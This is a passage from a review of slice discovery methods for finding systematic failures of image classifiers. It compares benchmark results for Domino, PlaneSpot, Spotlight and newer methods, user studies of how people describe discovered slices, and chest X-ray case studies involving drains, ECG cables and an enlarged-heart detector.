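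This result is a problem for Domino because correlation slices in photographs make up 520 of the 1,235 settings, more than any other kind. It also shows a weakness in the score, since the baseline gives the user all the misses together and someone still has to notice that most of them lack a drain.

Domino can also suggest a name for a slice. In photographs, its first suggestion was the slice's exact name or a synonym in 41.0% of the correlation settings, 39.0% of those with noisy labels and 34.7% of those with a rare slice. The name was among its first ten suggestions in 49% to 57% of settings. This is impressive given thousands of candidate phrases, but the first suggestion was wrong or only loosely related more often than not.

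Rare slices were harder to find than the other two kinds, whichever embedding the researchers used. All three kinds were harder to find when the planted effect was weak, for example when few labels in the slice were wrong.

### SpotCheck's shapes and photographs

Plumb and colleagues controlled everything in their images because knowing every failure of a model is impractical otherwise. The images show squares, circles, rectangles and text on a plain or speckled background, and the network has to detect whether there is a square. In each dataset, six to eight features vary, such as an object's colour, size or stripes. A slice is the set of images that share a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a speckled background, a striped orange square and text.

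Each of 100 networks was trained with one to three planted slices, in which every training image had the wrong label. The networks then misclassified nearly every new image from those slices and correctly classified 99% of the others.

They also planted slices in photographs from COCO, a public collection with labels for the objects in each picture, and trained networks to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. A slice might be "zebras" or "elephants with people". These networks also have failures that nobody planted, so the researchers could not compute a false discovery rate. They lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%, but discovery rates still fell sharply. A smaller test used OpenImages, another collection of photographs, with individual types of bird as slices and a recall threshold of only 30%.

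| Method | Embedding | Shapes: discovery rate | Shapes: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | The model's own | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | The model's own | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | A robust network | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The standard errors of the discovery rates are between 0.03 and 0.05, so the OpenImages results for the first three methods are too close to rank. Photographs were much harder in the COCO benchmark, where even the best method missed more than half of the planted slices, although it needed to recover only half of a slice's images for the slice to count as found.

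#### Several failures at once

On the shapes, every method found a smaller share of the slices when a network had two or three than when it had one, and the false discovery rate rose. Much of this happened because methods merged slices. If a returned group is half zebras and half elephants with people, each slice makes up only 50% of it, so the group counts towards neither under the 80% rule.

Plumb and colleagues checked where each method had put the images from the slices it missed. PlaneSpot had put 57% of these images into merged groups, and the other three methods had put between 33% and 39% there. The researchers then looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten networks with the worst merging. For eight of these networks, a person could easily see the slices as separate. The clustering step had merged slices that the embedding kept apart, so better clustering could recover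 some of the missed slices.

The same pattern appeared on COCO. Some networks did not learn the planted failures, so the researchers kept only 65 of 90. Networks were less likely to learn narrow slices such as "elephants with people" than broad ones such as "zebras", especially when there were several to learn. Among networks that learned all their planted slices, narrow slices made up 54% of the slices in networks with one slice and 40% in those with three. Simply comparing these networks would therefore have confused the effect of the number of slices with the effect of their narrowness. When the researchers used only broad slices, discovery still generally became harder as the number of slices grew.

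Domino outperformed PlaneSpot on networks with one broad failure but did worse on those with several. Plumb and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks with a single planted slice, including Domino's, give overly optimistic results, since a real model may well have several failures.

#### Very specific failures

Each additional feature roughly halves the number of images that fit a slice, so a slice with seven features has about a quarter as many images as one with five. All the methods except Spotlight found fewer slices as the number of features rose. On COCO, with only one slice planted in each network, all four methods did worse on narrow slices than on broad ones.

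The kind of feature that defines a slice also affects how easily methods find it. On the shape images, every method had trouble with slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. A person can easily describe this difference, but embeddings seem to capture it only weakly.

#### Tuning with the answers in hand

Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 extra networks whose slices they knew, and the discovery rate depended heavily on the settings. Domino's rate on these networks was 0.48 with its weight γ set to 5 and 0.72 with γ set to 10. Spotlight's was 0.88 when a spotlight had to cover at least 1% or 2% of the data, but below 0.5 when the minimum was 0.5% or 4%. PlaneSpot's was 0.57 when it ignored the model's confidence and 0.95 when it gave confidence a small weight.

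A developer with a real model has no list of slices to tune against, so results in practice are likely to be worse. There may also be no single best setting. Spotlight got the same average score with the 1% and 2% minimums, but the two settings gave very different results on slices with different numbers of features. A model with both a broad and a narrow failure might need two runs.

### Own or external embeddings

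Eyuboglu and colleagues kept Domino's mixture model fixed and changed only the embedding. For trained networks tested on photographs, CLIP did no better than BiT, a network pretrained on images without text. Both beat the tested network's own embedding by nearly 15 points of precision-at-10. The gain in these tests therefore came from using a large outside network rather than from CLIP's link between images and text, which Domino still needs to name a slice. CLIP did beat BiT in the simulated settings (0.570 against about 0.48), but simulated models have no embedding of their own to compare.

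On X-rays, with simulated models, the best image-text network scored 0.765 and BiT scored 0.695. The image-text network was trained on X-rays from the same hospital, though not on the test images, while BiT was trained only on everyday photographs. The higher score may therefore come from training on X-rays rather than from the radiologists' reports. On EEG data, an embedding trained on recordings paired with neurologists' reports scored 0.697, against 0.532 for one trained without text, but the comparison covered only 30 settings and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

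The tested network's own embedding did worst on rare and noisy-label slices. On correlation slices, it came much closer to the image-text embeddings in photographs and was competitive with them in X-rays. This is consistent with the previous section's point that a network has to register a cue to rely on it.

The result was the opposite on SpotCheck's images of shapes. When Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP in Domino with the tested network's own embedding, the discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80 and the false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02. They suggest that CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web, represents photographs better than drawings of squares and circles.

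How the researchers planted the failures probably matters as well. Every training image in a SpotCheck slice had the wrong label, and the networks learned to give the wrong answer for exactly those images. Since a network computes its answer from its embedding, the embedding must separate the slice from other images. By contrast, a network trained on too few images of a rare slice may not distinguish it at all. If only a few labels in a slice are wrong, training does little to make the network separate that slice from other images.

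The two studies also trained their networks differently. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their image networks from scratch for ten rounds, then compared their embeddings with those of much larger networks that had far more training. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million captioned images. Plumb and colleagues instead fine-tuned pretrained networks, which start with richer embeddings. Many developers now do the same, so a 15-point gap may overstate what they would lose by using their own model's embedding.

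The choice of embedding only partly explains the differences in scores, since PlaneSpot and Spotlight both use the model's own embedding but scored 0.48 and 0.14 on COCO. PlaneSpot's compression of the embedding seems to help a great deal. In a test on 50 other SpotCheck networks, its discovery rate was 0.85 with two dimensions and 0.53 with 16. Replacing its compression method with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, gave a rate of only 0.70 with two dimensions.

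A developer who suspects a rare or mislabelled subgroup therefore has good reason to try an external embedding that suits the images. If they suspect a shortcut, the model's own embedding may do just as well and is already available.

### Newer scores

#### Domino's settings again

Yu and colleagues tested MCSD, their method from the previous section, on dcbench, the public release of Domino's benchmark. It has 886 settings, all of them photographs. These are the average values of precision-at-10, in per cent:

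| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

MCSD leads by about 9 to 11 points. PlaneSpot, which came first on SpotCheck, comes last on all three kinds of slice. One likely reason is that PlaneSpot was designed for the model's own embedding, which did badly when Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it in these settings. The two benchmarks also measure different things, since precision-at-10 doesn't measure how much of a slice a method recovers.

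Yu and colleagues also scored the slices by manifold compactness, their measure of how closely a slice's images are linked, which needs no list of planted slices. It ranked the four methods in the same order as precision-at-10, except that Domino and Spotlight swapped places on correlation slices. This suggests that compactness could help compare methods on models whose failures are unknown. But MCSD's lead on this measure means little because MCSD searches for compact slices.

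#### Datasets with known biases

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets, each with two known slices. Waterbirds shows landbirds mostly against land and waterbirds mostly against water, so the slices are the birds on the wrong background. In the portrait collection CelebA, the network predicts a person's sex, and the slices are women with heavy makeup and blond men. MetaShift has cats that are mostly indoors and dogs that are mostly outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the network adds two handwritten digits, and the researchers coloured 90% of the "1, 1" pairs red and made "2, 2" pairs rare.

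The table gives precision-at-10 for concept bottleneck models that learned the concepts first and the classes afterwards.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE had two advantages here. Its list of concepts included the cues, such as the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum, and the model had learned to recognise them from labelled examples. A developer with such labels could check the model's accuracy on each background directly.

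CB-SLICE also clusters only the images that the model got wrong, while Domino and GEORGE cluster all images. In the invented hospital, untreated patients are 20% of all patients but 71% of the misses, so a method that clusters only misses starts with a much higher proportion of them. Konforti and colleagues also think this explains much of CB-SLICE's lead. Clustering only errors is a legitimate design choice, but it has little to do with concepts.

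The researchers also tested the older methods on ordinary networks without concepts. Domino with CLIP scored 6 to 19 points higher than GEORGE, which uses the model's own embedding. This agrees with the earlier tests on photographs, but the two methods also cluster differently, and the scores varied considerably between runs.

#### Real failures of object detectors

Zhang and colleagues at Apple built the GESD dataset from failures that nobody had planted. They ran four object detectors and one model that traces objects' outlines on about 12,000 images from COCO and two other datasets, one of driving scenes and one of faces, then pooled the mistakes. Three experienced researchers studied these mistakes and defined 21 slices for detection and 21 for outlining. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching individual objects to the slice descriptions and correcting the labels.

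On the detection slices, Apple's GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for earlier methods. The earlier methods were at a disadvantage because they were not designed to judge single objects. The researchers had to adapt some of them, for example by marking a whole image as wrong if any object in it was wrong. GH-ESD also starts from written descriptions of possible failures, the same form in which the experts defined the slices.

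The failures are real, but the test is partly artificial. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer for every object outside the 42 slices. This prevents methods from being distracted by real failures that the experts had not listed, but it also removes all the scattered mistakes that make real slices hard to see. The list also contains only failures that three people noticed and could describe, a limit it shares with a radiologist's audit.

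### Which scores are comparable

Two scores are comparable only if they use the same measure on the same models. Domino's 36% is the share of settings solved, PlaneSpot's 0.88 is the share of slices mostly recovered, and MCSD's 47.4% and GH-ESD's 0.73 are average shares of ten images. These scores can't be used to rank the methods or to show progress over time.

The same method can score differently on similar data. Eyuboglu and colleagues reported a precision-at-10 of 0.639 for Domino on rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, while Yu and colleagues measured about 0.52 on both kinds of slice in the public settings. Yu and colleagues found that Domino did worst on correlation slices, whereas Eyuboglu and colleagues found rare slices hardest. The two evaluations cover different sets of models, and Yu and colleagues may have run Domino differently.

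In all five papers, the method that the paper introduces gets the best overall scores. The results may still be right, but researchers know their own method best and choose the tests. PlaneSpot, for example, fell from first place to last when another group ran the comparison. Domino's lead over Spotlight is more stable. It holds on COCO, on the public Domino settings and on all four datasets with known biases, but not on SpotCheck's shapes, where Domino's embedding was a poor fit.

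### Planted and natural failures

Plumb and colleagues tried several ways to plant failures in 50 SpotCheck networks. Giving every image in the slices the wrong label always worked. With half of those labels wrong, only 36 of the 50 networks learned all the planted failures, and with 30% wrong, only five did. Leaving the slices out of the training data never worked, because the shapes were simple enough for the networks to handle combinations they had never seen.

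The method that reliably plants a failure therefore uses conditions that rarely occur in practice. It also makes the network wrong on almost every image inside the slice and almost none outside it. Plumb and colleagues also studied networks with ordinary training, and one natural failure they found was far milder. Earlier research had suggested that a network recognised the tench, a kind of fish, by the hands of people holding it. PlaneSpot's map indicated that the network instead struggled with tench under water. When tested on 40 new pictures of each kind, the network recognised 40 of the held fish, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those under water. With so few pictures, chance could almost explain a gap of that size.

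Some natural failures were also hard to cluster. Photographs of frisbees without dogs or people, another known failure, were scattered over the map like outliers. Other failures formed very small clusters or blended into neighbouring groups. A standard clustering algorithm would probably miss slices like these, so discovery rates for planted slices may overestimate how often natural ones are found.

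But the scores could also be too low. When a network has natural failures as well, a method that returns one of those instead of the planted slice gets no credit. Nobody knows which of these two effects is larger.

Researchers can plant only slices that they can describe and have labels for. Natural errors may form groups that no one can name, and a benchmark of planted slices can't measure how often that happens. Researchers also discard the models in which planting failed, so the scores cover only failures large enough to pass a cut-off.

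Finally, a program computes all these scores by comparing lists of images, without anyone having to understand a slice. For models whose failures are unknown, Plumb and colleagues propose having people describe what they see in a method's output, then checking those descriptions on new images.

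## Studies of people using the tools

A developer given a discovered slice has to turn it into a claim about the model, such as "it misses cars in snow", and act on it. Only a few studies have looked at whether the claims people make from slices are true.

### What practitioners made of Barlow

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* reports a study in which 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft spent an hour each with Barlow, the tool that describes failures by rules about image features. They each looked at two groups of ImageNet images and saw the error rate, sample images and pictures of the feature involved for each rule. All 14 could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could for both. The other four ran into features that mixed two things, such as sky and wires, or could not see how a feature's value related to the images. The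 first group was easy, however, because the researchers had picked it from five whose features online workers had found easy to describe.

The practitioners had many ideas about what caused the errors. One thought that a feature used for seat belts actually detected hair, and most wanted to collect more data to fix the problems. But the researchers did not test any of these ideas on new images, and the study had no comparison group. The gaps in error rate may also have been modest. In one of the paper's examples, purses without a buckle had an error rate of 42%, against 31% for all purses.

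### Checking what people wrote

Johnson and colleagues, the same four researchers who built PlaneSpot, trained a small network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and planted no failures in it. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from each of Domino and PlaneSpot and added four sets of randomly chosen errors as a baseline, for 60 slices in all.

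Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each described 12 slices. Three students described each slice, for a total of 180 descriptions. The students did not know which method had produced a slice. They saw its top 20 images with the errors marked in red, the model's accuracy on those images and on the whole class, and 40 random images of the class. They then wrote one description that fitted as many of the 20 images as possible and ticked the images it fitted.

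The researchers treated each description as a hypothesis that the model does worse on images that fit it. To test it, they used CLIP to rank the images of the class by how well they matched the description, then went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that they judged to fit. They did this without knowing the method or the model's answers, and they wrote down rules for borderline cases. For "people feeding a giraffe", an image had to show a person, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on the 100 images that best matched the name of the class.

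For 44 descriptions they could not find 15 matching images, which left 136 to test.

| Source of the slice | Tested | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 51 | 18 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 41 | 20 | 49% |
| Domino | 44 | 32 | 73% |

The counts follow from the published percentages and totals. (An appendix lists slightly different group sizes, which add up to 138.)

Only Domino's gain over random errors was statistically significant, and it remained significant at every cut-off between 10 and 40 points. The result is more credible because it went against the researchers' own method, which had beaten Domino on planted slices in the same photo collection. The significance test treats the 136 descriptions as independent, although three people described each slice and each person described twelve slices. With this overlap and only 20 slices per method, the evidence is weaker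 than the p-value (below 0.001) suggests, but the 38-point gap is large.

People who looked at 20 random errors and wrote down what the errors had in common were right about a third of the time, which is better than one might expect.

The share of correct hypotheses depends heavily on how the researchers found the matching images. CLIP seems to rank clear, central views of an object higher. The model being tested found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. The researchers therefore compared one CLIP sample with another. They then repeated the test in two ways, both using the whole class for comparison. The first used the same CLIP samples, and the second used images that matched the description better than they matched the class name, which gave harder images.

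| Test | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP sample against CLIP sample (main test) | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| CLIP sample against whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Harder sample against whole class | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage. All three tests may also make the hypotheses look slightly better than they are, because the matching images came from the same test set that the algorithms had searched, and the paper mentions no step to remove images the student had already seen. For a narrow description, those images could make up much of the sample.

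### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Students rated slices from Domino and PlaneSpot as easier to describe than random errors, and on average ticked more of the 20 images as fitting their description (about 13, against 9). But the number of ticked images was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct. Its rank correlation with the accuracy gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses from the two methods.

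The zebra example from Plumb and colleagues, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of zebras and the model recognises the zebra in 850. People appear in 200 of the photographs, and the model is right on 180 of these (90%). Since the 20 errors look alike, a slice discovery method may return exactly those 20. The user sees 20 zebras with people, all missed, and concludes that the model always fails on such pictures. But the model does better on them than on zebras without people, where it is right on 670 of 800 (84%).

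The slice is coherent, and the description fits every image. The reader learns that all the errors in the slice contain people, but needed to know what share of pictures with people are errors. The reader can't work out that share by looking at the slice.

A description can also fail by being too broad. "Zebras on grass" might fit 19 of the 20 images but also most of the class, so the accuracy gap would be close to zero. The instruction to match as many images as possible probably encouraged descriptions like this. With only 85 hypotheses from the two methods, the study also can't rule out a weak correlation of up to about 0.3. But it doesn't support the common practice of treating coherence as proof that a slice is a real failure. Measures such as manifold compactness can't prove this either, since they only measure how similar the images in a slice are.

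The students often disagreed about what they saw. All three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot (one was "broccoli on pizza"), and all three were different for 30%. The rule was generous, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. At least one annotator marked 48 of the 120 pairs of descriptions as equivalent, but both marked only 26. A single developer's description of a slice is therefore one of several plausible descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several candidate descriptions and test each.

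### Letting people search for failures

Several students said they wanted to see more images while they were working out a description. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced a tool for this, called AdaVision. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion captioned web images. The user marks some of the tested model's answers as right or wrong, and the next search favours pictures that both match the topic and resemble the failures. GPT-3, a language model, suggests further topics.

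Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field used the tool to test an image classifier, Google's commercial object detector and a captioning model. Each did one round with the full tool and one with a plain search, in random order and on different categories, with 15 to 20 minutes per round. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve participants found at least two failing topics with it, compared with one using the plain search. Among the failures they found, the detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow, and the classifier tended to label images of kitchen countertops as microwaves.

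A search that steers towards failures will collect many of them even if the model rarely fails on the topic, so Gao and colleagues also measured failure rates on new pictures. For six ImageNet categories, they took the five AdaVision topics with the most failures, searched by the topic's name for pictures that users had not already seen, and checked the first 50 that fitted the topic. They did the same with automatically written descriptions of Domino's clusters, after discarding those that were nonsense or did not mention the right object, which made up 62% of the descriptions from one captioning program and 33% from another.

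| Fresh pictures matching | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the category's name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino's descriptions (two captioning programs) | 8.6%, 7.3% | 20.4%, 25.5% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

ViT-H/14 is a much larger and more accurate classifier than ResNet-50. Gao and colleagues describe the failure rates for Domino's descriptions as close to the baseline. That is true if the baseline is the model's error rate on ImageNet's own images, but they point out that ImageNet counts as errors some answers that their test would accept. Domino's descriptions raised ViT-H/14's failure rate five- or sixfold compared with ordinary pictures of the same objects, but the rise was only six or seven percentage points, far below the 20 that Johnson and colleagues required.

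The comparison put Domino at a disadvantage. It could search only ImageNet's 50 validation images per category, while AdaVision's users could search billions. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six categories. Because a program wrote Domino's descriptions, the low rates may reflect poor descriptions more than poor clusters. In Johnson and colleagues' study, where people wrote the descriptions, Domino did well.

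AdaVision would be difficult to use in a hospital. Gao and colleagues say that LAION-5B may not suit biomedical images and that CLIP probably represents them less well.

### Engineers and clinicians since 2025

In *VISLIX* (2025), six engineers who work on driver assistance and autonomous driving thought aloud for 30 minutes while examining object detectors. The tool clusters a detector's errors, has a language model explain each cluster, and lets the user type in a hypothesis. The engineers liked it, and one noticed that some apparent errors were cars that the human labeller had missed.

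Their hypothesis tests were weak, though. One engineer suspected that snow was a problem and searched for cars in snowy weather, adjusting a slider until the group contained five false alarms and eight missed cars. The tool gave a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. But the search runs on written explanations, and the tool appears to write these only for errors. If so, snowy photographs in which the detector found every car would never appear in the results, the same problem as with the zebras. The language model's explanations also contained mistakes. According to one, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for part of the dog, but it had more likely drawn its box around only part of the animal.

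Another tool for finding subgroups, *Divisi* (2025), also had a think-aloud study, with data scientists. The research questions covered how the data scientists already work, what insights they reach and where they would use such a tool, but not whether their conclusions were correct.

Nobody seems to have published a study in which clinicians describe discovered slices and researchers then check the descriptions. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) come close in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They described slices of chest X-rays by testing which recorded attributes were unusually common in each. Some slices matched no attribute, and they say a specialist should examine these, but they did not try this.

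Clinicians could do better than students because they know what to look for in an X-ray, but they could also find the task harder than naming broccoli on pizza. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) compared dermatologists on skin images that several networks had all misclassified and on images that all had classified correctly. The dermatologists were less accurate on the misclassified images and agreed less with each other, with a kappa of 0.275 compared with 0.456 on the correctly classified ones (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If errors are concentrated in ambiguous images, a cluster of them may contain cases that doctors can't settle either.

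Expertise may not protect people from a misleading tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Even among the most experienced, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment tested advice on single patients, not on clusters that an algorithm labels "high error", but radiologists might trust those labels just as readily.

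### How to test a description

To test a description on new images, the developer first settles the description, with rules for borderline cases, and then gathers images that fit it without looking at the model's answers. The comparison images should come from the same kind of search, because of the bias that made broccoli look easy.

Testing a description on too few images can falsely confirm it. If a model is right on 80% of a class and does equally well on the described group, its accuracy on a sample of 15 images from that group will still be 60% or less about 6% of the time. With 40 images, this happens less than 1% of the time. A developer who tests dozens of descriptions with 15 images each should expect a few false confirmations.

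Johnson and colleagues also recommend looking for counterexamples, images that fit the description but that the model gets right. Most tools instead fetch the images that look most like the errors already found, which makes users more confident in their first guess. In the invented zebra collection, a search for counterexamples would find 180 almost immediately.

New medical images are hard to find because there is no web-scale collection of X-rays to search by text. Developers can instead label every case in the test set, as the radiologist did for chest drains. This works for a slice that an algorithm proposes if someone can recognise its defining feature in each image and the test set has enough cases that show it.

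## Slice discovery run on real chest X-ray collections

Researchers have also run slice discovery on medical classifiers without planted failures. These studies have no list of true slices to check against, so each needs other evidence that the groups it finds are real failures.

### Drains and the gap between men and women

Olesen and colleagues wanted to explain why chest X-ray classifiers perform differently on men and women. Earlier researchers had found that the classifiers did better on men for some diseases and on women for others, and that the gap remained after training on equal numbers of men and women. Others had tested whether breast shadows caused the gap and concluded that they did not.

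The team trained pneumothorax classifiers on the NIH and CheXpert collections, using one X-ray per patient and equal numbers of men and women. They compressed the model's own embedding to 128 numbers with an extra network layer, trained to predict the disease so that it would keep the information the model uses. They then clustered positive and negative patients separately with a Gaussian mixture.

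They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's predicted probability of disease and the right answer (1 for disease, 0 for none). If the model gives a 30% chance of a collapsed lung to a patient who has one, the squared difference is 0.7² = 0.49. A perfect model scores 0. The score needs no threshold. To avoid picking a small cluster that had scored badly by chance, they resampled the images in each cluster to get a range of scores, then chose the cluster whose range had the highest lower end.

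The worst and best slices differed in how many patients had a drain. The model did poorly on patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, and on patients with a drain and no collapsed lung. One sentence in the paper reverses this pattern, but the model was consistently more confident on images with drains, which supports the direction given here. The radiologist's audit had already identified the drain cue, so this result is a rediscovery.

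The link to sex was new. In the labelled CheXpert images, about half of the pneumothorax patients of each sex had a drain, but among patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of men had one and only 14.7% of women. A program that only detected drains would then have these AUROCs:

men: (0.505 + 0.770) / 2 = 0.64

women: (0.502 + 0.853) / 2 = 0.68

It would do worse on men even without using information about sex. In the NIH collection, a larger share of men than women with pneumothorax had drains, so the same shortcut would make the model do better on men if the men and women without pneumothorax were alike. The shortcut could therefore make a model do better on men in one hospital and on women in another.

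Olesen and colleagues tested this by comparing the AUROCs for men and women on CheXpert. The gap was significant on a test set with the natural share of drains (p < 0.001), but not when both sexes had the same share (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap. This is plausible, but a non-significant difference doesn't prove the gap is gone, and the size of the remaining gap with a confidence interval would be more informative than the p-value. The best and worst slices also differed in the patients' other illnesses, which the team mentions as another possible explanation. The drain labels cover only 972 CheXpert images and come from the non-experts described earlier.

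### ECG cables

The team then repeated the search for atelectasis, the partial collapse of lung tissue. The best and worst slices seemed to differ in how many images showed ECG cables, the wires used to monitor a patient's heart. To check, they labelled 100 random images from each of four slices.

| Patients | Worst slice: images with cables | Best slice: images with cables |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
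| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

Both rows are consistent with a model that treats cables as a sign of disease. This is the clearest case in which slice discovery on real medical data suggested a cue that nobody had planted or previously reported. Only 400 labels on well-chosen images were needed to show the pattern.

The evidence for cables is still weaker than the evidence for drains. The table gives the share of each slice that has cables, but a developer needs the error rate among all patients with cables. If the best and worst negative slices were the same size, the worst would contain 90% of their combined cable images, but the slices in between are unlabelled. The labellers were again non-experts. Cables may also be a sign that a patient is very ill, and very ill patients' X-rays differ in other ways, such as body position. Labelling cables across a whole test set would give the missing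 error rate, and editing cables out of images would help separate their effect from these other differences.

### Fifteen groups in an enlarged-heart detector

Bissoto and colleagues ran a larger study in 2026 on 223,228 CheXpert X-rays. Their network detects cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) with an AUROC of about 0.85. At the usual threshold, its sensitivity is 0.47 and its specificity is 0.94, so it misses more than half of the enlarged hearts.

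They used a simplified version of Domino that clusters CLIP embeddings together with the model's predictions but leaves out the true labels. A hospital could therefore assign new patients to a group before anyone knows their diagnosis. They formed 15 groups on the validation images and measured performance on 22,281 test images. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups (the abstract gives 0.90 as the upper end), compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and view. Accuracy differed significantly from that of the remaining images in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and in 8 of the 17 recorded ones. These are some of the discovered groups:

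| Group | Description from the records | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, pacemakers, Pacific Islanders, standing view | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| A9 | Women, positive predictions, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| A6 | None found | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
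| A4 | Support devices, otherwise unexplained | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| A14 | Support devices, otherwise unexplained | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| All test images | | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 |

### How much of the gap comes from sorting by prediction

Bissoto and colleagues present the wide range of accuracies as evidence that slice discovery finds failures that the records hide. But, as in their 2025 study, the clustering sorts images partly by the model's prediction, and the worst group, A5, consists almost entirely of positive predictions. Its accuracy is therefore nearly the same as the share of its positive predictions that are right. The published figures for the whole test set give that share for all positive predictions. An overall accuracy of 0.87 implies that about 15% of the patients have an enlarged heart, so

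right positive predictions: 0.15 × 0.47 = 0.070

wrong positive predictions: 0.85 × 0.06 = 0.051

share that are right: 0.070 / 0.121 = 0.58

The published figures are rounded, so the true share could be between 0.51 and 0.64. A developer could have found a group about as bad as A5 without any embedding or clustering, by collecting every image the model called positive.

In response to this kind of doubt, the team argues that sensitivity, specificity and AUROC also vary between the groups and don't depend on how common the disease is. But these metrics do depend on selection by prediction. A group made up of positive predictions has a sensitivity near 1 and a specificity near 0 by construction, and a group of negative predictions has the reverse. A5's AUROC is 0.67, but AUROC also tends to fall when a group contains only high scores, because the healthy patients left in it are the ones the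 model scored most like sick ones.

When the researchers replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images and text, most groups had different descriptions, but the worst was again a group of positive predictions with an accuracy of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.67. They take the similar gaps as a sign that embeddings trained on everyday photographs are good enough for X-rays. But the predictions may have produced the largest gap regardless of the embedding.

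Bissoto and colleagues also found in their 2025 paper that the gap between the best and worst groups grew as they gave the predictions more weight in the clustering. On skin lesions, with a weight of 50 instead of 10, they found a group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was right only 5% of the time, so it must have called nearly all the harmless ones malignant. A model that screens for a rare cancer raises many false alarms, and clustering with a heavy weight on predictions will group them together.

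Selection does not explain every difference in the 2026 study. Two groups of mostly side-view images, neither defined by predictions, had accuracies of 0.91 and 0.85. To find out how much the embedding adds overall, the researchers could compare each group with random images that have the same mix of positive and negative predictions.

### A score that follows the disease rate

How common the disease is in a group can distort other scores too. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) clustered skin-lesion images by a classifier's embedding and found seven groups. The Brier score was worst in groups with many malignant lesions, and they conclude that the model is less reliable on clinically severe cases.

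But a program that gave every patient in a group a probability equal to the group's malignancy rate p would have a Brier score of p × (1 − p). The last column below gives this score for the six groups with malignant lesions.

| Malignant lesions | Model's AUROC | Model's Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 0.82 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 13.7% | 0.76 | 0.109 | 0.118 |
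| 18.6% | 0.62 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| 27.3% | 0.75 | 0.176 | 0.198 |
| 36.4% | 0.61 | 0.226 | 0.231 |
| 66.4% | 0.73 | 0.196 | 0.223 |

The model's Brier scores closely follow those of a constant guess, so most of their variation between groups reflects the disease rate. The AUROC column is more useful because it shows that the model can hardly rank the lesions in two of the groups, which are not the groups with the most cancer. Olesen and colleagues avoid the effect of disease rate by clustering positive and negative patients separately, so every patient in a cluster has the same true label.

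### Matching groups to the records

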